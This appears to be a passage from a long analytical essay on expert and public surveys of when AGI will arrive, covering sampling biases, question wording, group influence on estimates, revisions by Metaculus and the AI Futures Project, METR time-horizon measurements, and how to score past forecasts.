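AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the TOP100 group's years as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the combined figures, probably entered in the wrong row. It also gives the PT-AI response rate as 43 percent, but 43 is the number of people who replied. The first error matters more because it makes the most cited researchers seem to agree with the AGI conference about the 50 percent year, when their date was ten years later.

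The PT-AI attendees were mostly theorists and often sceptical of big claims about AI, while the AGI attendees wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. These different outlooks showed more clearly in other answers than in the dates. When asked which research approaches might contribute most, 46 percent of the AGI group included whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), compared with none of the TOP100. The median AGI respondent gave a 90 percent chance that machines would be far better than every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level, while the median TOP100 respondent gave a 50 percent chance.

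### How much the AGI conferences moved the result

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that the largest group in the poll came from the AGI conference. People who specialise in building general intelligence might be expected to think it will come early. They were also the most likely to answer, receiving 20 percent of the invitations and supplying 42 percent of the answers. The EETN group received 46 percent of the invitations and supplied 15 percent of the answers.

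The published medians show roughly how much this matters, because the median of several groups together always lies between the lowest and highest of their separate medians. Without the AGI group, the combined 50 percent year would therefore be between 2048 and 2050, eight to ten years later than with it. The 90 percent year would be between 2075 and 2093, and the 10 percent year would stay within two years of 2022.

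So Walsh was right about the direction, but removing the AGI group wouldn't make the remaining answers a representative sample. They would still come from a mixture of philosophers, Greek researchers and famous professors, in proportions that depend on how many of each replied. There is no correct way to weight the four groups, because nobody drew them from a single population. The total of 170 may also count some people twice, because Müller and Bostrom counted the answers of anyone in two groups once in each.

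Response rates differed because of how familiar each group was with the pollsters and how its members were contacted. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the Oxford ones, so those attendees knew who was asking. Most people in the other two groups probably didn't. The pollsters also couldn't get individual addresses for the Greek association's members, so they wrote to a mailing list, and such a message is easier to ignore than a personal invitation.

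### The people who didn't reply

One written refusal survives, from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had given a keynote in Thessaloniki. He wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If many other people didn't respond for the same reason, the published dates are too early.

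Müller and Bostrom had tried to prevent this. In their questionnaire they avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which respondents might associate with a particular camp, and in their letter they urged people to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". But they also said in the letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's next book and gave its title, *Superintelligence*, so a sceptic could easily guess which camp the survey came from.

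To find out what nonrespondents thought, the surveyors picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three replied. The published comparison gives only the differences between these late answers and the rest of each group, but adding the differences back recovers the years. The two TOP100 respondents averaged 2015, 2025 and 2030 for the three thresholds, far earlier than their colleagues. The PT-AI attendee's 50 percent year comes out as 2083 when calculated from the group's mean and 2103 when calculated from its median. Both calculations should give the same year for a single person, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. Either way, that answer was decades later than the group's median.

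They found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but warned that the sample was too small for confidence. It is hard to learn anything from the sample, because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and someone who answers only after a personal email probably has milder objections than Dreyfus did.

### Selection before and after the invitation

People can be missing from a poll for reasons other than refusing to answer. First, the organisers decide whom to invite. A list of the most cited authors of all time favours older researchers, and critics of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security objected mainly to its guest list. People also choose which events to attend, usually long before anyone thinks of polling them. Those present then decide whether to answer. Finally, some polls, including the Summit's, publish only the answers of people who consent.

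Small differences at each stage can add up. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 300 expect AGI by 2040. A conference on AGI attracts 60 of those 300 but only 35 of the other 700. When the organisers send out a form, 42 of the 60 return it, along with 14 of the 35. The share expecting AGI by 2040 is 30 percent in the whole field, 63 percent among attendees and 75 percent among those who returned the form.

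Even if all 95 attendees had answered, the result would have been 63 percent. A high response rate therefore shows only that the people asked were willing to answer. The AGI group had the highest response rate of the four, but choosing to attend an AGI conference in 2012 probably revealed more about a person's views than belonging to the Greek association did.

To check for bias in who replies to ESPAI, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents to the 2023 round with 589 people who didn't respond. They found that people working in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66 percent, people with at least 1,000 citations 69 percent, and people in Asia 84 percent. These gaps are fairly large, but apart from the region where people had studied, the characteristics had little connection with when they expected HLMI.

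### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to correct for the makeup of Müller and Bostrom's sample before Walsh did. In March 2016 AAAI, the field's main professional association, sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions to AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41 percent) replied. Respondents included Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks.

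| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni's sample was more distinguished, but he also changed the question. He used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which is much harder to achieve than a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical person. He also didn't specify a probability, so his result, like the votes of 1972 and 2006, can't be converted into a 50 percent year.

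Etzioni presented the result as evidence that experts don't see superintelligent AI as a threat, treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that his figures were entirely consistent with the poll he was criticising. More than half of the TOP100 had given a date more than 25 years away for a 50 percent chance of merely human-level machines, so most experts would choose the band beyond 25 years for superintelligence. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the risk, had chosen that band himself.

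They seem to be right that the two polls don't conflict. But they also wrote that Etzioni's headline could have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That goes too far in the other direction, because someone who ticks "more than 25 years" may only think that arrival is more likely than not. In his published response, Etzioni welcomed the agreement that claims about risk should rest on data and left the remaining differences to be settled later.

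### Walsh's experts and newspaper readers

Walsh used the same definition and three thresholds as Müller and Bostrom, so his survey is a better test of whether the AGI attendees had made the original dates too early. In early 2017 he collected answers from 200 authors at two general AI conferences and from 101 robotics researchers. For comparison, he put a link to the survey in an article on The Conversation, a news site written largely by academics, and 548 readers responded.

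| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics researchers | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The AI authors' 50 percent year was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's combined date and 11 years later than the TOP100's. This supports Walsh's suspicion that researchers who don't specialise in AGI would be more cautious. The readers came closest to the combined date, differing by a year.

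Question order may explain some of the difference, however. Walsh's respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation before they answered the question about dates, whereas Müller and Bostrom's had only chosen promising research approaches. In ESPAI, people who first considered particular jobs and then all occupations gave much later dates than people who were asked about tasks. Question order is less likely to explain the gap of more than 20 years between Walsh's experts and readers, because both groups had just gone through the same 70 jobs.

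Walsh's 90 percent years for the experts are his least reliable figures. Respondents chose from a list of dates that ended with 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and he estimated the medians by interpolating between neighbouring dates. A median of 2109 or 2118 falls beyond the last date on the list, so it depends on the year he assigned to "after 2100". He also reported no response rate for the experts. For the robotics group, he kept sending questionnaires until he had at least 100 replies.

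The readers weren't typical of the public either. Eighty-five percent had a degree, and all of them had just opened an article about an AI program beating top poker players.

### The American public and researchers from Asia

A 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans produced even earlier dates. According to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter in the AI governance centre's report on American attitudes, the median respondent gave a 54 percent chance that machines would be better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. When the researchers pooled the answers using ESPAI's method, the 50 percent year was 2026, compared with 2061 for the experts ESPAI surveyed in 2016.

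The form of the question can't explain this 35-year gap, because the Americans were given years and asked for probabilities, which in ESPAI leads to later dates. The definition probably explains some of it, since ESPAI's requires machines to beat all workers at every task. GovAI doubts that the definition matters much, partly because a 2017 pilot survey found similar dates using what GovAI calls ESPAI's definition. But the pilot wording that GovAI prints requires only the intelligence of an average human being, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's, so the pilot can't rule out the definition as a cause.

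The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious about 2028 than the whole sample, giving a median of 50 percent. The gap was wider for 2068, by which time they gave a median of 73 percent, compared with 88 percent for the whole sample. Some technical education seems to make people more willing to believe that the technology might take a very long time.

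Experts' forecasts also differ by where they studied. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues report that people who had studied in Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those who had studied in North America in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023. Nobody has established why this difference exists. Citations and years in the field had no significant effect on forecasts in 2023.

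The lower response rate among researchers who studied in Asia probably has little effect on ESPAI's headline date. If 40 percent of the people invited had studied in Asia and were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, they would make up about 34 percent of respondents. Correcting for that six-point gap would move the date earlier by less than a year. The effect on a small poll could be much larger. A workshop in Singapore and one in California might get noticeably different dates even if both invited researchers with the same publication records.

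### When people can see each other's hands

Respondents to all these surveys could answer without seeing anyone else's answer. In a conference room, people may look around before they raise a hand. Suppose a speaker asks 20 people whether they give AGI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2035, and eight of them privately do. Three of those eight are well-known researchers, and they raise their hands at once. If three of the other 12 people follow them, the speaker counts 11 hands and reports that most of the room expects AGI by 2035. Someone who privately puts the chance at 45 percent would have to shift by only five points to raise a hand.

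Jan Lorenz and colleagues measured this kind of influence in a 2011 experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students estimated facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, five times in a row. Between rounds, some students saw nothing, some saw the average of their group's answers and some saw every answer. Seeing other people's answers made the estimates converge and the students more confident, but the group's average became no more accurate. The true value also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so that range would have misled an outsider about where the truth was likely to lie.

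The result is easier to understand with an identity that holds for any set of numerical guesses:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their guesses

Suppose five people give 2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2060 as their best guesses for when AGI will arrive, and it arrives in 2055. Their mean guess, 2042, is 13 years too early, so its squared error is 169. The variance of the guesses is 106, and the individuals' average squared error is 275. If the five had first discussed the question and each moved halfway towards the mean, the mean and its error would be the same, but the variance would be 26.5 and the individuals' average squared error 195.5. The guesses would run from 2036 to 2051 and no longer include 2055 in their range.

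The main reply to Lorenz's team follows from the same sum. The psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out that social influence had made the individual students more accurate, even though it hadn't helped the group's average. Listening to other people can therefore improve a person's own forecast, but anyone measuring what a group believes, or how much its members disagree, should collect their answers before they talk.

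In a larger experiment in 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that influence can also improve the average. When everyone had equal influence, the people with the worst first estimates tended to revise them most, which pulled the average towards the truth. When everyone saw one central person's answers, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. A famous researcher who speaks first at a meeting is in a similar position, although the experiment used estimation tasks with known answers, not forecasts of new technology.

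Shared reading influences answers more slowly. Five colleagues who have all read the same forecast may give nearly the same year without discussing it, as Conjecture suspected its employees had done with Metaculus's 2031. Secret ballots don't prevent this, but asking people what they have read and when they last changed their minds would at least show how many independent opinions the poll contains.

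### Answering alone, then talking, then answering again

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the benefits of discussion without letting the most confident speaker decide the result. Experts answer separately and anonymously. A coordinator then shows them a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and they answer again. In the experiments Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed in 1999, Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in two. Many of those studies tested students on general-knowledge questions, so they are only indirect evidence about experts forecasting AGI.

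The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert first looks into the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees the anonymous estimates and discusses the reasons behind them, without having to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tried it in 2018 with 76 people who forecast 14 future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. Once the outcomes were known, pooled group answers were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the second round had improved both.

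They also found that discussion helped clear up ambiguous wording. This could be especially useful for AGI forecasts, because two people whose 50 percent years are 2030 and 2060 may discover that one was thinking of software work and the other of physical work such as plumbing.

The reports on the AGI polls described so far include no comparison between a show of hands and written answers from the same room, and no measure of how much discussion changed people's years. Michie's two forms at Lake Como in 1972 could have been used to measure the effect of discussion. The forms were signed at AGI-09 and anonymous in Oxford two years later. Müller and Bostrom note that the Oxford group was somewhat more guarded despite a significant overlap in attendance, but the two polls' questions also covered different milestones, so the difference can't be attributed to anonymity.

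The closest thing to a test is the 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk that Ezra Karger led. Its 169 participants forecast alone, then argued in teams and updated their forecasts. Over several months their views on the major risks hardly converged, and they disagreed most about AI. People with settled opinions on AI may be harder to influence than students guessing Swiss crime figures. But the tournament participants had months to write out their arguments, so the result may not apply to a vote in a conference room, where people have a few seconds to answer.

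A room poll could copy the main steps of the IDEA protocol in about half an hour. Everyone would write down their 20, 50 and 80 percent years, the organisers would show the answers anonymously, and people would discuss the definition and their reasons before writing their years again. Publishing both rounds would show how much the answers changed after the discussion.

### Are AI researchers the right experts?

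All of this assumes that the surveys sample the right people. AI researchers know what current systems can do and why past projects failed. But a forecast of AGI also depends on how many chips are available, whether investors will pay for them and whether governments intervene, and most researchers have no special training in any of these. They also have to turn their judgement into probabilities, which is a separate skill.

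Many respondents haven't thought much about the subject. In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 7.6 percent said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would be developed. Grace and colleagues cite the low figure as a good sign, since it means people with strong views on AGI didn't dominate the survey. But it also fits the suspicion that many respondents formed their opinions while answering the questions. Polls of people who have thought hard about AGI have the opposite problem, because those people often started thinking about it after deciding it might come soon.

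Grace and colleagues defend asking researchers because researchers know the technology, but they also point out that when answers to a question vary widely, few of them can be close to the truth. They recommend combining the results with evidence from hardware trends, economic analysis and specialist forecasters.

The usual alternative is to ask people with good forecasting records, but those records come mostly from questions settled within a few months or years. Someone good at forecasting next year's elections may not be good at forecasting a technology decades away, and nobody has a long record of 25-year forecasts.

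So far, this choice hasn't made much difference to the dates. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a median of 2043, four years before ESPAI's date for HLMI. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a conditional 50 percent year of 2047 and its experts gave 2050. These gaps are smaller than the one between Müller and Bostrom's AGI and TOP100 groups, whose members were all experts on AI in some sense.

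The choice of respondents matters more for questions about danger than for questions about dates. In Karger's tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Müller and Bostrom's groups also disagreed more about danger than about dates. On average, the AGI attendees gave a 24 percent chance that human-level machines would lead to an existential catastrophe, while the TOP100 gave 8 percent. Pollsters who ask about both dates and risks may therefore need to choose respondents more carefully for the questions about risks.

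## How have the forecasts changed, and have any proved right?

In the ESPAI rounds, the 50 percent year for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then fell to 2047 in the 2023 round and to 2042 in the December 2024 round.

From 2022 to 2023 the 50 percent year came forward by 13 years, but the 10 percent year only moved from 2029 to 2027. In proportion to the time remaining, though, the two changes were similar. The wait until a 10 percent chance fell by about 43 percent, from 7 years to 4, and the wait until a 50 percent chance fell by 35 percent, from about 37 years to 24. Rounding either 10 percent date by a year would change the 43 percent figure a lot, so the small difference between the two percentages means little. A poll that reports only an early threshold can make a large change of opinion look minor.

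Over a longer period, from 2016 to 2023, the 10 percent year moved later, from 2025 to 2027, while the 50 percent year moved 14 years earlier. Anyone who followed only the 10 percent year would have thought researchers were becoming more cautious. Grace and colleagues report the same opposite movements for the automation of all occupations.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 task questions. The forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. About 14 months also passed between the rounds, so the average wait shrank by a little over two years. For a task that had been eight years away, that is a cut of more than a quarter, not far from the cut for HLMI.

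### New evidence, new people and the calendar

A group's date can move because its members have seen new evidence, because different people answered, or simply because time has passed.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose Dana, whose 20, 50 and 80 percent years were 2030, 2036 and 2056, reaches the end of 2030 without seeing AGI and has learned nothing else. She has to drop the 20 percent she gave to the years through 2030 and scale up the remaining 80 to 100. Her new 50 percent year is the one in which her old curve reached 60 percent, because 20 plus half of 80 is 60. If the curve rises evenly from 2036 to 2056, that happens in 2043. Her 50 percent year has moved seven years later, although her opinion of the technology is the same.

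Researchers' opinions can change even when their forecast year stays the same. The 2016 ESPAI forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2025, so six years without HLMI should have made the 50 percent year a few years later. By 2022 it had instead moved slightly earlier, which suggests that researchers had become a little more optimistic, or that the new respondents were more optimistic than the old ones.

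Reports of shrinking timelines often count the time that passed between surveys as part of the change. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) described the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. Portfolio similarly reports a fall from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Of that 27-year drop, eight years are elapsed time and 19 are a real change in the forecast date.

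New respondents are harder to rule out as a cause of the 13-year shift in 2023, because ESPAI recruits separately for each round. The wider choice of venues doesn't seem to explain the shift. A different set of people from the same conferences could have different views, but the sample was large, and the combined forecast had moved by only one year in the previous six years. New evidence is the most likely cause. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two rounds, but the survey can't show which developments persuaded people.

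### Forecasts that moved later

The public forecasts on Metaculus haven't moved in one direction. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports medians of 2028 for the site's looser AGI question and 2040 for its stricter one on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. In April 2023, when Conjecture polled its staff, Metaculus users were forecasting 2031.

According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Metaculus's 25 percent year was 2029 and its 50 percent year was 2033 in February 2026. Both were two years later than they had been a year before, so the wait for a 50 percent chance had grown from about six years to seven. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, a year without it would move the forecast back by one year. The other year of delay needs another explanation, such as new evidence or a change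 in who was forecasting, since anyone can join or leave. Metaculus's definition of AGI also requires general robotic abilities, which 80,000 Hours says are lagging, so slow progress in robotics may have pushed the forecast back even as software improved.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's 50 percent date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

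In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave separate forecasts for the same milestone, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

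The three forecasters' 10 percent dates are within five months of one another, but their 90 percent dates are up to 40 years apart. They work together and use the same model, so their disagreement about the 90 percent dates isn't due to different definitions or information.

The forecasters had estimated how much computing power an automated coder would need in three ways: from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But each method fed into the same larger model, so a mistake elsewhere in that model would affect all three.

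Less than three months later, they decided the model had missed something important. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that using AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

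All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. This is a system that a company would keep over all its human researchers if it had to choose. In August, Kokotajlo had given such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a milestone much closer to AGI than automated coding.

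The forecast dates moved later in December 2025 and earlier in November 2026 because of changing estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The December model assumed a smaller speed-up, which was a large part of why its dates were later. METR's report suggested that the speed-up was already large.

The evidence for that speed-up has serious gaps. METR thought progress could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, and a figure near the low end would have fit the model's forecast much better. Infobae reports that Anthropic, citing confidentiality, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that the measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since. Lifland and colleagues published within five days and said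 their modelling might contain errors, although they doubted that these would overturn the main conclusion.

### Has AGI always been about 20 years away?

People often dismiss forecasts like these by saying that AGI is always 20 years away, and some data support the claim. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years in the future. A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to interest people but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

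A third is a lot for a window of about ten years, but nearly two thirds of the predictions fall outside it. The collection also consisted of predictions that people had chosen to make in public. Someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to write an article about it, so very late dates are probably too rare in the data. Many predictions were a single year with no probability, so Armstrong and Sotala had to decide how to interpret them.

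Polls avoid some of these problems because respondents don't have to volunteer a prediction. The table shows how many years away the 50 percent year was in several polls. In the 2022 tournament, led by Ezra Karger, participants forecast when the first AI system would pass a long Turing test and three other tests.

| Poll | 50 percent year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, Turing test, 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
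| Oxford, 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 2060 | about 37 |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | 2046 | 24 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

These polls don't support the joke that AGI is always the same distance away. Only three of the eleven waits are between 15 and 25 years. If the wait were constant, the forecast date would get a year later every year, but in ESPAI it has moved earlier in every round, and the wait has fallen by more than half since 2016. However, the polls define the target differently and can't show what people thought before 2009.

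Forecasters could have always put the 50 percent year 20 years away without contradicting themselves. If the chance of AGI arriving is about 3.4 percent every year, the 50 percent year stays 20 years away until AGI arrives. The chance of still not having AGI halves every 20 years, so the chance of going 60 years without it is one in eight. Sixty years without AGI would therefore be a reason to suspect that the yearly chance was lower than 3.4 percent in that period, but a one in eight outcome is too likely to refute the forecast.

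### What a passed date proves

A date that passes without AGI can be only weak evidence against a forecaster who thought it might arrive by then. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 10 percent chance by a certain year, another gave it 1 percent, and the year ends without AGI. The first had given that outcome a 90 percent chance and the second 99 percent. Dividing 0.99 by 0.90 gives a *likelihood ratio* of 1.1 in favour of the second. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the second by 52 to 48.

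| Chance the first person gave AGI by that year | Ratio in the sceptic's favour if AGI doesn't arrive | Ratio in the first person's favour if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 50 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 80 |

If a forecast's 50 percent year passes without AGI, a reader who had trusted it equally with a forecast that gave AGI little chance by then should now favour the second by about 66 to 34. If an 80 percent year passes, the split becomes 83 to 17. A missed 80 percent year therefore counts heavily against a forecast, while a missed 10 percent year is hardly any evidence against it.

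In the old polls, the dates missed so far are mostly 10 percent years. At AGI-09, the median 10 percent year was 2020 for both passing a Turing test and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. For Müller and Bostrom's respondents, the median 10 percent year for human-level AI was 2022. Both years passed without such machines, but the median forecasts gave them only a one in ten chance of arriving by then, so the misses don't make the polls failures. They also don't show whether the same people's 50 percent years, between 2040 and 2045, are too early.

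Counting many missed dates doesn't make the case much stronger. Ten independent ratios of 1.1 would multiply to 2.6, but ten polls with 10 percent years around 2022 all depend on the same fact, that AGI had not arrived by then. If AGI didn't exist by 2022, it didn't exist by 2020 either, so the earlier date adds nothing.

Forecasts for 2030 will allow a sharper comparison. In Karger's tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31 percent chance that a system would pass a demanding Turing test by 2030. These are different events, so the comparison is rough. If neither happens, the superforecasters will have given the correct outcome only 1.4 times the probability that Samotsvety did (99 percent against 69 percent). If both happen, Samotsvety will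 have given the correct outcome 31 times the probability that the superforecasters did.

The AI Futures Project's forecast for the automation of all white-collar work can be checked even sooner. If this milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the result will favour a sceptic who gave it a 1 percent chance over the group's forecasters by a ratio of between 1.5 and 2.8, depending on the forecaster. The project's model has arguably already done worse. If AI really was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, that would favour a rival model that had given this a 40 percent chance over Kokotajlo's version by a ratio of more than 10.

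Judging these forecasts assumes that people agree on whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026, more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said it already had, so they would not count a forecast of 2027 as missed.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Forecasts of smaller milestones are easier to check. In 2023 Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 ESPAI forecasts for narrow tasks, using the median answers. For each milestone, he judged from public information whether AI had already reached it. He then compared the outcomes with the researchers' probabilities using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the two, counting an outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

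The researchers scored 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been later by a factor of 1.5, and 0.29 if all had been earlier by the same factor. By Levermore's count, the forecasts implied that AI would have reached nine milestones by then, and it had reached ten. The researchers had therefore judged the overall pace well.

They did less well at telling which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that AI would reach ten of the 32 tasks, and gave each a 31 percent chance, would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody knew the total in advance, so the comparison isn't fair, but it shows that the score mostly reflects a good estimate of the total. Levermore also had to make some subjective decisions about what counted as reaching a milestone. He took probabilities directly from the stated points instead of fitting curves, which he thought made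 the forecasts look more cautious than they were.

Researchers in later rounds were too pessimistic about at least one task. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2022 respondents thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. The 2023 respondents said 2025, although AI may already have been able to do it when they answered and certainly could by 2024. Some of this error may come from misjudging what AI could already do, more than from misjudging future progress. The organisers keep ESPAI's original tasks in the survey whether or not they think AI has already done them, so a respondent who hasn't noticed a success, or who has a stricter standard, will give a later date.

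### Time horizons

The Forecasting Research Institute has also compared its LEAP panel's forecasts with a benchmark that gives results sooner. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the panel's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

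On 8 May, METR's result for the Mythos preview raised the record to 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the experts expected in over eight months, and it had passed the public's forecast. The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few panelists may have answered after the result came out.

The panel may not have misjudged the long-run trend by the same amount, because METR adds models in batches and a single strong release can catch a forecaster out. But the panel's longer forecasts also look slow. The experts gave a 50 percent chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that the length of task frontier models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months in METR's update of 20 November. By extrapolation, the 80 percent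 horizon would have reached eight hours in October 2026 if it had grown at that rate since May.

METR's own staff made a more successful forecast. In an informal poll, they gave a 68 percent chance that a measured time horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026. In May, METR estimated that Mythos had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. That may not count as exceeding 16 hours, and METR considered measurements beyond that length unreliable with the tasks it had. Faisal reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, which would mean the forecast was right.

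A single correct forecast at 68 percent is weak evidence of skill, because 68 percent is less than 1.4 times the 50 percent that a coin toss would have given. METR's staff were also forecasting their own measurements. A clear result above 16 hours required both a better model and longer tasks from METR, and the staff knew more than anyone else about whether METR would add those tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

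The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75 percent, and taking the median gives 84 percent. They later raised the main estimate to about 75 percent as more data came in. By November, however, they thought that AI's contribution to the speed of research, which matters most for what comes next, was five months ahead of the scenario.

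### From milestones to a date for AGI

Someone who forecasts milestones well may still forecast AGI's arrival badly, because they also need to know which milestones AGI requires. In Karger's tournament, the superforecasters' 50 percent year for "advanced AI" was 2060. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. But in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070. The organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters saw AGI as much further away than "advanced AI". That makes sense if they think a machine could pass all four tests and still be far from replacing workers. If so, AI could pass the tests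 exactly when forecast and the date of AGI would still be almost as uncertain as before.

Time horizons have the same problem. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. Suppose two people agree that the horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. One thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of a working month, about 170 hours, and the other thinks it needs ten working years, about 20,000 hours. The first expects an automated coder in seven or eight months, and the second expects one in 32 months. Until the first date passes, every new measurement will fit both forecasts equally well.

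The measurements may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with answers a computer can check. Using data on messier research work inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Faisal similarly reports that no model met METR's standard on tasks that depend on judgement.

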